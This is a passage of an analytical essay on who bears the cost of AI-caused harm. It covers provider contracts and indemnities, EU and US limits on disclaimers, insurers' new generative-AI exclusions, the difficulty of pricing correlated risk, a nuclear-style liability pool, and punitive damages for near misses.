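Suppose B pays A $40,000 a year on Anthropic's terms, and D wins $100,000 over the image C requested. If D collects from B, A's intellectual property indemnity doesn't cover the loss, because D's complaint is about privacy. B accepted the service "as is", so it would have to show that A broke the contract or was careless, and even then could recover at most $40,000. If D collects from A, A can demand the whole $100,000 from B, because the claim relates to a photograph that B's user uploaded. B therefore bears most of the loss whichever company D sues, unless it can't pay. A would lose its right to collect from B to the extent that D's claim arose from A's own violation of the law.

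These terms weaken A's reason to prevent the harm. In the earlier comparison of precautions, A's filter was the best protection, but A had a reason to install it only if it bore at least 40 per cent of the loss. B could offer to pay for the filter, but a small customer of a large provider can rarely bargain. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) finds that customers often also bear the risk of an agent's actions unless they negotiate hard.

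The intellectual property indemnities show that providers will accept open-ended risk in some circumstances. They chose the training data, so they can judge how likely a copyright claim is, and customers worried about being sued might otherwise not buy. According to an unsigned comparison by State of AI, Microsoft and Google also cover claims over their models' output if customers leave the safety filters on. A could offer B the same bargain for sexual images and pay D's claim if B had kept A's filter running, so that A would bear the cost if its own filter was bad.

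Another approach is to buy a result instead of a tool. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* suggests that the vendor could run the agent as part of a service and remain responsible for the quality of the work, as an ordinary contractor would. This suits invoice processing better than B's business, because a vendor can check an invoice against a known answer.

Usage policies work differently, because the penalty is losing access to the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers the end users of products built on its models, and Anthropic may suspend access if it suspects a violation. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns that a company running a customer-facing chatbot may therefore be at risk from its own users' behaviour. Being cut off would probably be worse for B than paying D, so B has a strong reason to control customers like C. Companies in the middle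 of the chain also pass these rules on. DataRobot, which resells access to several providers' models, binds its customers to each provider's terms in its *AI Policy* (2026).

### When the law overrides the terms

The EU's new Product Liability Directive forbids companies to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person by contract. Neither B's terms with C nor A's terms with B would therefore protect them from D's claim. The companies may still divide the loss between themselves. The Directive expressly allows a manufacturer that builds a small software maker's component into its product to waive its right to recover money from that maker. If A were a start-up and B had agreed to this, B would bear the whole cost of A's defect.

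Small customers get less help. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed making unfair terms imposed on small firms unenforceable under the AI Act, but the final Act left this out. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but the agreement doesn't have to settle who pays for harm. Under the EU's Data Act, some unfair terms between businesses aren't binding, but this covers only terms about data.

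National and state laws also limit what a contract can exclude. In England, a company cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and its standard terms can exclude liability for other losses only if the exclusion is reasonable. But EM Law (2026) notes that disclaimers between businesses may create a "contractual estoppel", which stops a company that agreed not to rely on the AI's output from later claiming that it did. California law, which governs Anthropic's American contracts, does not let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that a company can't even cap damages for wilful injury. California's limits would matter little if A had only been careless. Colorado's ban on shifting liability is stricter, but it covers only liability for one's own discrimination.

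### What insurers cover

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, and companies assumed they covered it. According to Fenwick, insurers are now starting to address AI expressly, more often by excluding it than by covering it. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. *Insurers Start Excluding AI Risk in Some Policies*, a broker's article, lists three exclusion forms. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

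| Exclusion | What it removes | What it could mean for B |
|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes some invasions of privacy) caused by generative AI | No cover for D's illness or loss of privacy |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | Only the personal and advertising injury | No cover for D's loss of privacy, but perhaps some for an illness |
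| ISO form CG 35 08 | Claims under cover for products and completed work | No cover under that part of the policy |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Claims over the use or development of AI, in policies for company directors, professional mistakes and managers of employee benefits | No cover for directors whom D sues for ignoring warnings |

According to the broker's article, about 86 per cent of American property and casualty policies contain some ISO wording. The exclusions could therefore spread quickly, though the figure doesn't measure how many insurers have adopted them. Carrier Management (2026) reports that some insurers may charge an additional premium for AI risks instead of excluding them, and that customers' resistance at renewal will affect the outcome. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) says that cyber or property policies may still pay for some losses, such as those caused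 by the failure of a logistics platform.

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. That policy would help B if an update broke its filter, but perhaps not if the filter had always let through one request in a hundred. C probably has no cover, because home insurance normally excludes harm that the policyholder intended.

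### Why rare, shared losses are hard to insure

Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million claim, and the claims are independent. An insurer covering them all should expect about ten claims a year and more than twenty less than once in 500 years, so it can manage with about $20 million in reserve. If investors want an 8 per cent return on that reserve, the insurer needs $1.6 million a year for them and $10 million for claims, or $11,600 from each company.

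Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance per year that one flaw produces a claim against every one of them. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer must be ready to pay $1 billion at once. Investors would want $80 million a year to keep that much available, so each company's premium would rise to $90,000. Many customers would refuse to pay it, and the insurer might prefer to exclude the risk.

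Experts at the October congressional event that Keith covered said that shared vulnerabilities and rapid changes in the technology would make AI risks hard to price. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes.

The same panel discussed compulsory insurance. It would pay for harm when the company at fault could not, at least up to the policy's limit, and would give insurers a reason to inspect a developer before covering it. But if no insurer offered the policy, the requirement would amount to a ban imposed by insurers rather than the legislature. Motor insurance avoids this problem because crashes are common, mostly independent of one another and usually small enough for insurers to cover.

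### The nuclear model

American nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Insurers offered only $60 million of cover per plant, and electricity companies would not build plants without protection against larger claims. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and extended it in 2024 to the end of 2065. The Act now provides cover in layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
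| Insurance | The operator's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Shared pool | Every reactor operator, after an accident at any of them | Up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 per cent surcharge, or nearly $16 billion from about 95 reactors |
| Anything above that | Nobody is obliged to pay, but Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation | Not fixed |

The total is a little over $16 billion. Operators pay into the pool only after an accident, in yearly instalments, and the money covers the public's claims even if a supplier caused the accident. The pool has never been used. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, which the first layer covered.

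An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If ten leading developers each promised $2 billion, the pool would hold $20 billion, less than a tenth of the "hundreds of billions" in damage that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets as its threshold for severe harm. The same failure might also hit all the members at once and leave them needing the pool when none of them could afford to contribute. But each developer would have a reason to watch its rivals, because it would pay for their accidents. Nuclear operators set up a joint safety institute within a year of Three Mile Island, although electricity companies competed less fiercely than AI developers do.

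Critics call Price-Anderson's liability cap a subsidy because the public bears any losses above it. Suppose an AI developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but with a $20 billion cap, the industry's expected liability is only $20 million. A safety measure that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year. It would save the industry only $10 million, so the industry would have no financial reason to buy it.

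Defenders of a cap usually reply that every company already has one, because it can't pay more than it owns. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 the operator couldn't pay and the government had to finance the compensation. A pool raises the amount that victims can collect and pays them without a search for the company at fault. This reply is convincing for a small developer but much weaker for Google, which owns far more than $2 billion and would be protected by the cap. A better design would keep the pool and make the developer that caused the harm liable for the rest, up to the value of its assets.

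The size of the subsidy is also hard to estimate. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor, while in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000. Estimates for AI would probably differ even more, because nobody can yet calculate its failure rates.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The threat of a lawsuit won't deter anyone from causing a catastrophe that would destroy the company responsible or the courts. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making companies pay for that risk earlier in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His proposal covers cases where an AI system causes a harm that the company can pay for, but the same conduct could have caused a far larger harm that it couldn't. The court would add punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss,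 to reflect the larger risk.

Suppose a developer's agents are expected to cause ten $1 million break-ins and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster's expected cost is $100 million, or $10 million per break-in. Under the proposal, the developer would pay $11 million for each break-in, which covers the full expected cost of its risk while it still has money. The proposal is designed to make the developer pay for the risk of a disaster even if the disaster never happens.

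American law is an obstacle to this use of punitive damages. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil's reason for awarding them applies even to a careful developer. The Supreme Court has also said that awards more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in this example the ratio is ten to one. Legislators could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

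A judge or jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and a tenfold error in the probability would change the award tenfold. Developers might respond by hiding small, embarrassing incidents, or by preventing them without reducing the larger danger. The proposal works best where the same precaution prevents both the small incidents and the disaster, as better isolation of test agents probably would. California and several other states don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so the developer could not pass this cost to an insurer, though a developer without the money still would not pay it.
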